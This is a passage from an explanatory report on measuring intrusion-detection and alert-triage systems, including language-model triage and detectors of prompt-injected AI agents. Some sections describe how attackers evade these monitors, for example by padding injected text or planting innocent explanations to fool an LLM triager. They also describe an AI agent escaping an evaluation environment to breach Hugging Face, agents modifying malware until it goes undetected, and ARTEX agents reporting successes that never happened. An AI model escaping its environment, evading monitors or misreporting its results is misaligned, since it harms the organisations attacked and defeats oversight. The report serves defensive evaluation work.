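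Deleting old rules that raise few alerts saves analysts little work and can cause them to miss incidents. Rules that nobody had updated for more than two years were the only ones to detect ten of the 42 incidents. One such rule, written for the Zeus malware and last changed in 2014, detected a different infection that used a similar technique.

### Combining weak signals

The two-hour rule, which required a machine to look suspicious twice in one day, is one of several ways to combine weak signals.

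**Grouping by user or machine.** A monitor can add up all the signals that concern the same account or computer. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests a version in which each account or machine has a risk *r* between 0 and 1. A new signal of weight *w* changes the risk to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Two signals of weight 0.5 bring the risk to 0.75, enough for an alert at the paper's threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so an intruder can avoid the alert by waiting six hours before triggering the second signal, which brings the total to only 0.625.

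The paper's weighting divides a signal's score by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times a day that its rule fires, so a signal from a rule that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth of its score. In a simulated company with a limit of ten false positives a day, replacing a milder discount with this one raised the share of attacks found from 10% to 49%.

In a simulation, passing some of the risk to connected accounts and machines raised the share of attacks found across several systems from 62% to 81%, with the same signals and the same limit. The simulation assumed that every system kept complete logs and that the monitor could match identities across them. Real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory lack those links, and on them the paper's methods found the test attackers within the limit only once.

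Yang and colleagues grouped alerts differently, scoring each machine by how rare its combination of alert types was that day. All three successful attacks in the later period stood out, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

The order of alerts can also indicate how serious they are. A password-guessing alert followed by a login and a large download is more worrying than the same three alerts in another order. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests DeepCASE, which uses a neural network to work out which earlier alerts on a machine are relevant to the latest one. DeepCASE groups similar sequences, and an analyst labels each group after looking at a sample. New sequences that resemble a labelled group get its label, and unfamiliar ones go to an analyst.

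Teuwen and colleagues tested an automatic triage system on 24.5 million alerts, of which 616 came from attacks they had replayed. The extreme imbalance made the system's verdicts and explanations worse. Switching off noisy rules first reduced the imbalance and improved the results, so rules still need tuning even with automatic triage.

A causal graph links each system event to the events that caused it. For example, it might show that an email program opened a document, the document started a script, and the script read a password file. Analysts can follow the links backwards from an alert to find how the activity began. One method, NoDoze, ranks alerts by how unusual the surrounding chain of events is. If each of three steps follows the one before it in 10% of ordinary cases, the whole chain occurs in about one case in 1,000. But these graphs grow quickly because a busy program reads or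 writes thousands of files, and most of the links are unrelated to the attack.

**Decoys.** A decoy is an account, file or server that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Normal use is close to zero, so a monitor doesn't need to learn what it looks like. Suppose the company plants decoy passwords on its machines, employees and maintenance software set them off ten times a year, and an intruder uses one 30% of the time. Precision would be about 3%, compared with 0.01% for the company's monitor, although the decoys' detection rate would be much lower. These figures are invented. Yang and colleagues list decoy servers among their centre's data sources but don't measure how well they worked. An intruder who recognises the decoys can avoid them.

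A team can also wait after a first signal to see what happens next. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates the best waiting time before acting when few users are intruders. The exact solution is hard to apply, so the paper also gives a simpler rule, which did better in simulations than acting after a fixed number of signals.

### Two further checks on each alert

Suppose the hypothetical company adds two automatic checks to its monitor. One might test whether the program involved is new to the company, and the other whether the account has used the machine before. Each check confirms 90% of real alerts and 1% of false ones, and their errors are independent.

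If the company keeps only the alerts that both checks confirm, the 8,760 false alerts a year fall to 8,760 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.9. Overall detection falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Precision rises from 0.01% to about 45%.

That looks like a solution to the base-rate problem, but it is not the cheapest way to use the checks. At the same costs as before, the options compare as follows:

| Alerts investigated | False alerts a year | Detection rate | Precision | Net saving a year |
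|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,760 | 0.90 | 0.01% | $4.06 million |
| Confirmed by at least one check | 174 | 0.89 | 0.5% | $4.45 million |
| Confirmed by both checks | 0.9 | 0.73 | 45% | $3.65 million |

Requiring both checks is worse than requiring neither, because the losses from additional missed attacks exceed the savings from fewer investigations. Requiring only one removes 98% of the false alerts while missing very few additional attacks.

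### When checks make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for repeated alerts on one machine. A new backup system is an unfamiliar program running under an unfamiliar account, so it could pass both checks for the same reason.

The table shows how precision changes if the company requires both confirmations but false alerts pass the checks more often than expected. Overall detection stays at 0.73.

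| False alerts that pass the first check | Of those, share that also pass the second | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.9 | 45% |
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50% | 44 | 1.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 788 | 0.09% |

In the second row, the correlation between the two checks' errors is only about 0.09, but there are ten times as many false alerts. The last row shows a different mistake: the company may have measured the 1% rate on ordinary activity, but the checks only see activity odd enough to trigger the monitor. A check that wrongly confirms 1% of ordinary windows might confirm 30% of those that trigger the monitor.

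The number of false alerts to investigate depends less on correlation between the checks' errors if analysts investigate every alert that at least one check confirms. If each check still passes 1% of false alerts, that number stays between 88 and 175 a year, whatever the correlation. With the 30% rates it would be about 4,500, so this rule also needs checks tested on real alerts.

Checks can also miss the same attacks. The overall detection rate is then higher than 0.73, because the errors are concentrated on fewer attacks, but the attacks that get through look normal in every respect and may well be the work of the most capable intruders.

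### A test at a Dutch bank

In *Finding Harmony in the Noise* (2024), Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues combined alerts from four security systems at ING, a bank with more than 50,000 employees. They grouped the alerts by user and day, added data on web use, and trained a model to recognise days when an attacker had compromised a user. In the main test, the model found all 592 attacks with two false positives. The best hand-written scoring rule found 259, with five false positives.

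Almost none of the 592 were real. The bank's red team, staff who attack their own company as an exercise, had produced only 12 user-days of attack data. Roelofs and colleagues used a standard technique to generate 2,940 artificial examples by blending the real ones, then split the full set between training and testing. As a result, the test examples closely resembled those the model had learned from. Attacks also made up 5% of the test set, compared with 0.02% of the original data.

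A separate test used the following month's data, with no artificial examples. The data included one four-day red-team exercise, which the model detected on the third and fourth days. This counts as two detections out of four if each day is treated as a separate attack, or one out of one, two days late, if the exercise is treated as a single attack.

The study gives better evidence that the workload fell. The four systems produced about 1,600 alerts a day in the test month, and the combined model typically raises two or three a day in regular use. That is still roughly 900 alerts a year, most of which are false unless the bank suffers hundreds of intrusions a year.

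False positives rose from two to 31 when the model was trained on junior analysts' escalations instead of the incident team's final verdicts. Analysts escalate many alerts that have benign causes, and a model trained on those escalations learns to flag similar activity.

### Language models that sort alerts

Language models can read an alert, search the surrounding logs and explain a verdict, so they are an obvious candidate for triage. In an early test, reported in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 98 of 100 alerts and flagged none of the 50 false ones. But 50 false alerts are too few to measure a low error rate, and the true false positive rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, in a queue where one alert in 10,000 is real rather than half of them, fewer than 0.2% of the alerts it flagged would be real.

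Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested a more realistic task, in which the model started with a single alert and had to choose what to search for. They compared five common ways of organising the reasoning of GPT-4.1, now an old model, on 1,247 alerts. Each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

One reason was that the model often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, when it might have searched in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own verdict made the results worse, because it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones. This is another example of correlated checks, since the review started from the same evidence and reasoning.

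Tsegai and colleagues then used separate agents to investigate, challenge and judge. The judge needed stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and could ask for another search. This design missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18% of the queue. The judge corrected 31 proposed verdicts and overturned no correct ones.

The test set makes that success hard to interpret. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false positives. Most of the attacks were scans, which an ordinary centre would count as failed attempts. The failures of the five simpler designs are more informative, because they occurred even though the attacks were easy to separate from harmless alerts.

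*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measures which alerts a model removes from the analysts' queue. In its simulated company, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks. Attackers could make it remove more attacks by writing innocent explanations into fields they controlled, such as a job's description. Training a small model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, made it close more alerts from unfamiliar types of attack.

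For the hypothetical company, such a model would cost more than it saved. Removing 90% of the false alerts would save $394,000 a year, but losing 31% of the detected attacks would cost about $1.4 million. The model would save money overall only if it lost fewer than about 9% of the detected attacks.

People make similar errors, though they seem more inclined to escalate alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Their escalations have a likelihood ratio of only about three to five, compared with six or seven for the model in the simulation, but they miss far fewer attacks.

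In the paper's best design, fixed rules send the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close any other alert only if it is at least 90% confident and the risk score is not too high. With Gemini 4 as the model, the whole system delivered 61% of attacks to analysts with 5.8 false positives a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in the first three simulated companies, but dismissed four in three new ones. The system found only 17% of attacks of types not used to tune it, and most of the misses probably occurred in the detection stages.

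### Automatic containment and human review

An automatic system can also act on an alert, for example by blocking an address or disconnecting a machine. In the running example, a $50 investigation is worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.001%, and a $5,000 disconnection if it exceeds 0.1%. With two independent checks, each kind of alert calls for a different response:

| Checks that confirm the alert | Chance that it is real | False alerts a year | Response |
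|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0001% | 8,586 | Close it |
| One | 0.09% | 173 | Ask an analyst |
| Both | 45% | 0.9 | Disconnect the machine |

An analyst could also review the alerts in the last row before anyone disconnects the machine. That would avoid about $6,000 in needless disconnections for each real attack. But if the delay raised the chance of a $5 million loss by more than about 0.12 percentage points, disconnecting at once would be cheaper.

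Hours can pass between an alert and a response. In the database break-in that Yang and colleagues describe, the first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, two minutes after the attacker got in, but an analyst did not cut off the server until 7:11. By then the attacker had used it to try thousands of passwords on other networks. Automatic blocking had stopped the attacker's scans of other machines inside the organisation, but not the activity of the server itself.

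That centre's automatic blocker handled 45% of all alerts in the later period. About 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. That rate would be intolerable for a more drastic action, but temporarily blocking an outside address usually does little harm, and the centre can easily undo it.

If wrongly shutting down a server that takes a company's orders costs $1 million, an automatic shutdown is worthwhile only when the alert has at least a 20% chance of being real. An alert that passes two independent checks has a 45% chance. But if the checks aren't independent, and one in ten of the false alerts that pass the first also pass the second, the chance is only 8%, and an automatic shutdown would lose money on average. An attacker who knew the rule could also trigger it deliberately to take the server offline.

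Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security centres avoid automatic actions that could disrupt the business, because they have seen too many false positives. In their survey, 18 of 20 practitioners agreed that detection needs a person in the loop. But people can fail to act on real alerts. In 2013, a new security tool at the American retailer Target detected malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. The tool could have deleted it automatically, but the security staff had switched that function off. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

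## How a detector is tested when real attacks are few

In the running example, the company's monitor catches 90% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless windows. A real company would have to measure both rates, but with one intrusion a year it would have almost no data for measuring the share of intrusions caught.

### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose a monitor catches all 30 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of that result is (1 − *m*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10%. With *n* attacks and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks takes about 300 attacks without a miss, and the company would need about 300 years to experience that many intrusions.

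If the monitor catches 27 of the 30, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 98%.

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. For half of the company's alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100 million. Verifying that takes about 300 million harmless windows without a false alert, or nearly three and a half years of the company's activity. A monitor that exactly met the target would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. One false alert in that time would extend the test to about five and a half years. From a one-month trial without a false alert, the company can conclude only that the monitor probably raises fewer than about 37 a year.

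These formulas assume that test cases are independent. Yang and colleagues' grouping method identified all three successful attacks in their later period, and those attacks had set off 1,114 alerts. Counting each alert as a separate success would put the miss rate below 0.3%, but with only three attacks counted, the miss rate could be as high as 63%.

### Substitutes for real attacks

Researchers get more attacks in three main ways. They stage attacks on a working organisation, insert recorded or simulated attacks into its logs, or use a labelled public dataset.

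Staged attacks take place among real activity, but they need skilled people and produce little data. The red team at the Dutch bank ING supplied only 12 user-days. Inserted attacks, such as those Teuwen and colleagues replayed to a commercial security centre's monitors, are easy to repeat, but their records may differ from the surrounding ones in ways that a real intruder's would not. Public datasets let researchers compare detectors on the same data, and many published figures for network monitors come from them, but the most popular datasets have serious faults.

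### The DARPA data of 1998 and 1999

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded two early tests that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes five weeks of traffic on a network that imitated a small government site. The laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and eight research groups took part.

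For privacy reasons, the laboratory generated both the attacks and the ordinary traffic artificially. McHugh objected that the laboratory had published almost no evidence that its ordinary traffic resembled real traffic. The laboratory claimed that it matched traffic from Air Force bases, but the only specific similarity it reported was in the words and word pairs used in emails.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much this mattered by building a detector that "could not possibly work". It read one byte of each packet that opened an incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value was absent from the training data. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. This was about as good as the four best systems in the original competition, which caught 40–55%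 of the attacks they were designed to detect.

This method worked because the attack-free traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, half of which appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so a new address probably belonged to an attacker. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 outside addresses, and more than half appeared only in the second half of the data. When they mixed the server's traffic into the simulation, the same detector detected no attacks.

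Attack packets could also be identified by a counter that each router along the way reduces by one. According to a letter in KDnuggets (2007), the counter was 126 or 253 in all malicious packets, and 127 or 254 in almost all harmless ones. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines. A detector that learned this difference would score very well in the test, even though it would be useless elsewhere.

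Researchers kept using the DARPA data and a simplified version of it, the KDD Cup dataset, because they had nothing better. Bhatia and colleagues used the 1998 DARPA data for the MIDAS results reported earlier. JAM, a project that applied card-fraud methods to intrusions, also used it.

### CIC-IDS2017

*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) describes CIC-IDS2017, a popular later dataset that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days in July 2017. The dataset contains harmless traffic and 14 types of staged attack.

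The institute used a program called CICFlowMeter to summarise each connection in about 80 features. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that a timing flaw made the program end some connections at the wrong point. The program also miscalculated features and misidentified protocols, and the dataset had mistakes in its labels and in the attacks themselves. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), other researchers have since repaired or rewritten the program and rerun it on the original packets, so several versions of the dataset now exist. Studies also leave out different attack types, which *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) criticises because it makes their results hard to compare.

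Even a corrected version of a dataset contains few examples of some attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) started with 2.1 million connection records from one such version and removed 384,774, nearly all exact duplicates. The remaining records included 171,634 of one kind of flooding attack but only 104 of web attacks and 36 of infiltration, in which an attacker gets inside the network.

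Zaro then tested whether detectors recognise kinds of attack that were missing from their training data. Some researchers approximate new attacks by altering known ones, so the study measured both. It set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate and recorded these detection rates:

| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, altered to evade detection | Attack types left out of training |
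|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (decision trees) | 100% | 99.7% | 76% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 100% | 99.7% | 40% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 99.9% | 91% | 26% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 99.9% | 95% | 23% |

Testing on altered attacks is therefore a poor substitute for testing on new ones. The averages also obscure how much the results varied by chance between training runs. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of unfamiliar botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four.

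At the same false positive rate, an isolation forest caught only 10.5% of attack records on average and an autoencoder 4.6%, even though anomaly detectors should have an advantage here because they don't train on attacks. Both had AUROCs of around 0.9. They scored most attacks higher than typical harmless traffic, but lower than the most anomalous 1% of it.

### Common mistakes in published tests

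In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper made at least three. Six of the ten have clear examples in tests described so far:

| Mistake | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the detector will meet in use | Attacks made up 5% of ING's test set, but 0.02% of the original data |
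| Data snooping | The detector trains on information it would not have in practice | A random split puts records of one attack in both the training and test sets |
| Spurious correlation | The detector learns an accident of the dataset | The router counter in the DARPA packets |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the detector with a simple method | A packet-count rule beat Kitsune on the Mirai recording |
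| Base-rate fallacy | Readers expect the test's results to hold when attacks are much rarer | GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly when half of them were real |
| Lab-only evaluation | The detector never runs in realistic conditions | Harmless traffic stopped when the Mirai attack began |

Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%.

Arp and colleagues measured the effect of sampling bias on a detector of malicious Android apps. When the harmless apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, the detector caught 96% of the malicious apps. When both came from Google's store, it caught 85%. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, which would have been easy to overlook. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from.

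Many researchers know about these problems. Of the 49 authors who answered a survey about the reviewed papers, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security research, but only 46% thought it was easy to avoid.

### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

The same mistakes appear in the much newer field of detecting hijacked AI agents. These agents use tools such as email and web browsers, and an attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in text that a tool returns. Some detectors look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's tool calls. They protect agents that are under attack, so the results below do not measure how well detectors catch an agent that is breaking into a network.

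Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. Six did not test the detector on data from a second source.

They then ran their own tests, starting with AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial agent sessions. One detector, mentioned earlier, used a simple statistical model of which tools an agent called and how it behaved. It has an AUROC of 0.879 but raises 12 false alerts for every real one when 2% of sessions are attacks.

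Its precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test set. In the table, the 2% row gives the published precision, and the other rows apply the same detection and false positive rates to other attack rates:

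| Share of sessions that are attacks | Ordinary harmless sessions only | The test set's mix | Hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| 10% | 42% | 31% | 18% |
| 2% | 11.7% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A more complex detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, had an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 24% at a 2% attack rate. But its advantage depended on familiar tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid them all, its AUROC fell to 0.674, while a model that used only general behaviour stayed at 0.830. With the threshold unchanged, the network's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this.

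Both the simple model and the network also relied on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to the malicious text cut the simple model's detection rate from 77% to 3% and the network's from 68% to zero. The test did not measure whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

A detector that read the full text of each session seemed almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. By the 3/*n* rule, its true false positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in 100,000 were an attack, its precision would be about 0.2%. The detector had also learned patterns specific to the program that generated the data. Its strongest sign of a harmless session was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and under 5% of attacked ones.

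The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs by real AI models, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The task was learnable, because the text-reading detector scored 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs. However, that score is suspect because five fixed phrases appeared in nearly all the successful attacks and in no harmless run.

Only AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did well on AgentDojo without training on either dataset. It has a language model read the user's request and the agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 but flagged 17% of harmless runs, so its precision would be 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs, which raises precision to 32%, but the same combination's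 precision on AgentDrift was only 5.4%.

Judging whether an action serves the user's request may carry over to new settings better than learned patterns do. The evidence is limited because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, and the test included only 392 harmless runs.

### Language models reading a machine's logs

*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on logs of what programs did on individual machines. The logs came from two exercises, E3 and E5, in a later DARPA programme and from a simulated company network called NodLink. Each model picked out suspicious commands, and a program then gathered the files, processes and connections linked to them. The model used these to reconstruct the attack and list the items involved.

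Precision varied enormously between recordings. These are the results for three of the models on five of the nine recordings:

| Recording | Malicious events | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 52 of 39,198 | 69% | 81% | 56% |
| E3 THEIA | 64 of 121,263 | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| E5 CADETS | 18 of 83,323 | 28% | 20% | 0.9% |
| E5 THEIA | 56 of 112,741 | 21% | 8% | 0.9% |
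| NodLink WIN10 | 136 of 2,411 | 84% | 69% | 52% |

Models with high precision had often flagged few events. On E3 THEIA, the published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only seven events, six of them malicious, and missed the other 58 malicious events. With so few flags, the 95% interval for its precision runs from 42% to nearly 100%. GPT-4.1 had perfect precision there but found only four of the 64 malicious events. A few detected events may be enough to alert an analyst, who would still have to reconstruct most of the attack.

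The test was also easier than real monitoring because Sun and colleagues cut each log to the known time of the attack plus an equal period before and after it. With ten times as much harmless activity and the same false positive rate, the 86% precision on E3 THEIA would fall to 38%.

The models may also have seen the public reports on these attacks during training. Sun and colleagues left the datasets' names out of the prompts and found no sign of memorised answers. But the logs still contained distinctive names such as "vUgefal", a malicious program identified in the E3 documentation, so memorised reports could still have helped the models.

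They conclude that language models are better suited to triage and investigation than to being the main detector. All nine models date from early 2026 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

### What a sound test reports

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how much precision changes with the base rate, using a detector that looks for economic announcements in market prices. Real announcements made up 100%, 82% and 10% of the cases in three sets, and the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18%, respectively. Axelsson's formula predicted 17.7% for the third set, whereas averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%.

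So a sound test reports the detection and false positive rates, along with the precision calculated for every base rate users might plausibly face. If the example company doesn't know whether to expect one intrusion in ten years or ten in one year, its monitor's precision could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1%.

The formula works only if the false positive rate stays the same, so testers should measure it separately for each kind of harmless activity. Suppose a monitor flags 1 in 1,000 windows in which someone installs new software and 1 in 20,000 other windows. If 5% of windows involve new software, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,000. An organisation that installs software twice as often would get nearly 50% more false alerts, and could calculate that in advance from the separate rates.

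An evaluation should also report the counts behind each rate and a confidence interval. For 27 catches in 30 attacks, the interval is 73–98%. That range hardly affects the company's precision, but it means the monitor could be preventing anywhere from $3.7 million to $4.9 million in losses a year. The interval should count each attack as one case, however many records it left. If a detector's results vary between training runs, as Zaro's did, the evaluation should report several runs.

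Two simple checks would have exposed many of the faults described here. Researchers can run a trivial detector on the same data, as Mahoney and Chan did, to see whether quirks in the dataset make the attacks easy to identify. They can also change whatever an attacker controls, such as the length of a text, and test the detector again.

Finally, the data used to train the detector and set its threshold should predate the test period. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earlier part of the CIC-IDS2017 traffic and tested them on the later part, false positive rates rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, although the whole recording covers only five days. The same proportional rise would increase the example company's false alerts from 8,760 a year to between 12,000 and 14,000. A longer test period would show more of this drift, and it would have to last at least a month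 to guarantee that it includes a monthly job.

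## How AI assistance changes the traces an intrusion leaves

The intrusion tests described so far used attacks by people or fixed scripts. Since late 2025, AI developers and security companies have published cases in which an AI model did much of the intruder's work. These publishers chose notable cases, and some sell defences against such attacks, but several accounts are detailed enough to show what a monitor could have seen.

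### The documented cases

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to run an espionage campaign. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, people reportedly did little more than choose targets and approve the theft of data. Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported. Because the group had connected open-source security-testing tools to the agent, many of the campaign's traces would probably have resembled those of an authorised test.

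Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-linked group that used AI agents to automate the upkeep of its malware. The agents checked whether security products detected the malware. If one did, they modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected, then prepared it for use again. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also abused legitimate sign-in procedures to reach victims' cloud email and registered its own devices on their systems.

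*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The intruder entered through an unpatched programming notebook on the internet and copied two cloud credentials. It used these to request a stored login key 12 times in 22 seconds, from 11 internet addresses. With that key, it opened eight sessions on an internal server and copied a database in under two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but the published timeline runs for 69 minutes. About an hour passed between the intruder finding the credentials and using them, and the rest of the attack took six minutes.

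In July 2026 an AI agent escaped from an evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the discovery to the company's anomaly-detection system. A language model sorted the security alerts, and the correlation between several of them revealed the break-in. This is the clearest published example of anomaly detection catching an AI-driven intruder, although the agent was not working for criminals or spies and may have made little effort to hide.

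The most widely used tool in these reports is ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets AI agents test a system's security. It appeared in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* summarises an alert that the FBI issued on 13 November. ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alerts, but some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim.

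One ARTEX campaign attacked customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Sign-in attempts peaked at 2,900 a minute, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Infosecurity Magazine says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' environments, but Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

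### Number of techniques and stage of attack

Security teams may be unable to pick out dangerous intruders by the number of different techniques they use. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 actions to techniques in ATT&CK. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online.

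Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The correlation between this score and the number of techniques was 0.27, so that number accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the scores. The November 2025 campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

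The stage at which people used AI was often more informative. About two thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to write malware, but only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This modest gap may partly reflect the scoring method, which gives such techniques more weight.

The difference may also be shrinking. Between the first and second halves of the study, the use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the increase.

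The study is only indirect evidence about what monitors can detect, because Anthropic could see what people asked its models to do, while a victim sees only the results. Malware written elsewhere, for example, leaves no record on the victim's network until the attacker uses it. The sample also leaves out anyone Anthropic did not catch.

### Speed and breadth

An AI agent can issue commands much faster than a person can type them, which should make it easier to detect. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a large network of decoy servers, including one that imitated a server giving AI agents access to tools, among them a tool for obtaining cloud credentials. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that an intruder there carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or 7.4 a minute.

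By the CUSUM formula given earlier, this pace could make detection much faster. Suppose an administrator's account normally issues one command every two minutes, and the company allows one false alarm a year across 10,000 such accounts. If commands follow a Poisson distribution and the test updates every minute, it takes nearly two hours to detect an intruder who issues one command a minute. It detects an intruder working at the pace seen on the decoy in less than two minutes, after about 13 of the 94 actions.

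Real administrators run scripts that issue hundreds of commands at once, so a usable threshold would have to be much higher. The advantage is therefore smaller than the formula implies, and it depends on how often an account's legitimate activity comes in bursts.

Breadth helps detection only if the monitor groups events in the right way. In the Sysdig case, no address made more than two of the 12 requests, so a limit on requests per address would not have stopped them. Grouping the requests by credential would have shown one credential in use from 11 addresses within 22 seconds.

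If the attackers in the ConnectWise campaign had spread 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute evenly over 2,250 customers, each customer would have seen about 1.3 a minute. The cloud provider could easily detect the combined attempts, but a single customer might not detect its share.

AI agents sometimes work slowly. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026) describes attacks on East Asian universities with Cairn, another open-source framework. In one, an agent tried more than 30,000 combinations of credentials in a little over six hours, which any count of failed logins would catch. In another, an agent made 148 attempts on a database over 16 hours, about nine an hour. Both attacks failed, but the second was slow enough to escape many rate limits.

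### Whether AI intruders will stay noisy

Google's threat analysts reported in November 2026 that current AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The tools leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to spot, but the analysts expect attacks to become harder to detect as the tools and models improve.

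That forecast is credible because an AI agent can slow down with little disadvantage. At one command a minute, the intruder on the AWS decoy would have needed just over an hour and a half for its 94 actions, which is still faster than many investigations. An operator running dozens of agents at once would lose little by making each one wait.

Some of the noise comes from mistakes, which are harder to remove. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* cites research in which the security company Check Point found that ARTEX agents still fail and report successes that never happened. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes.

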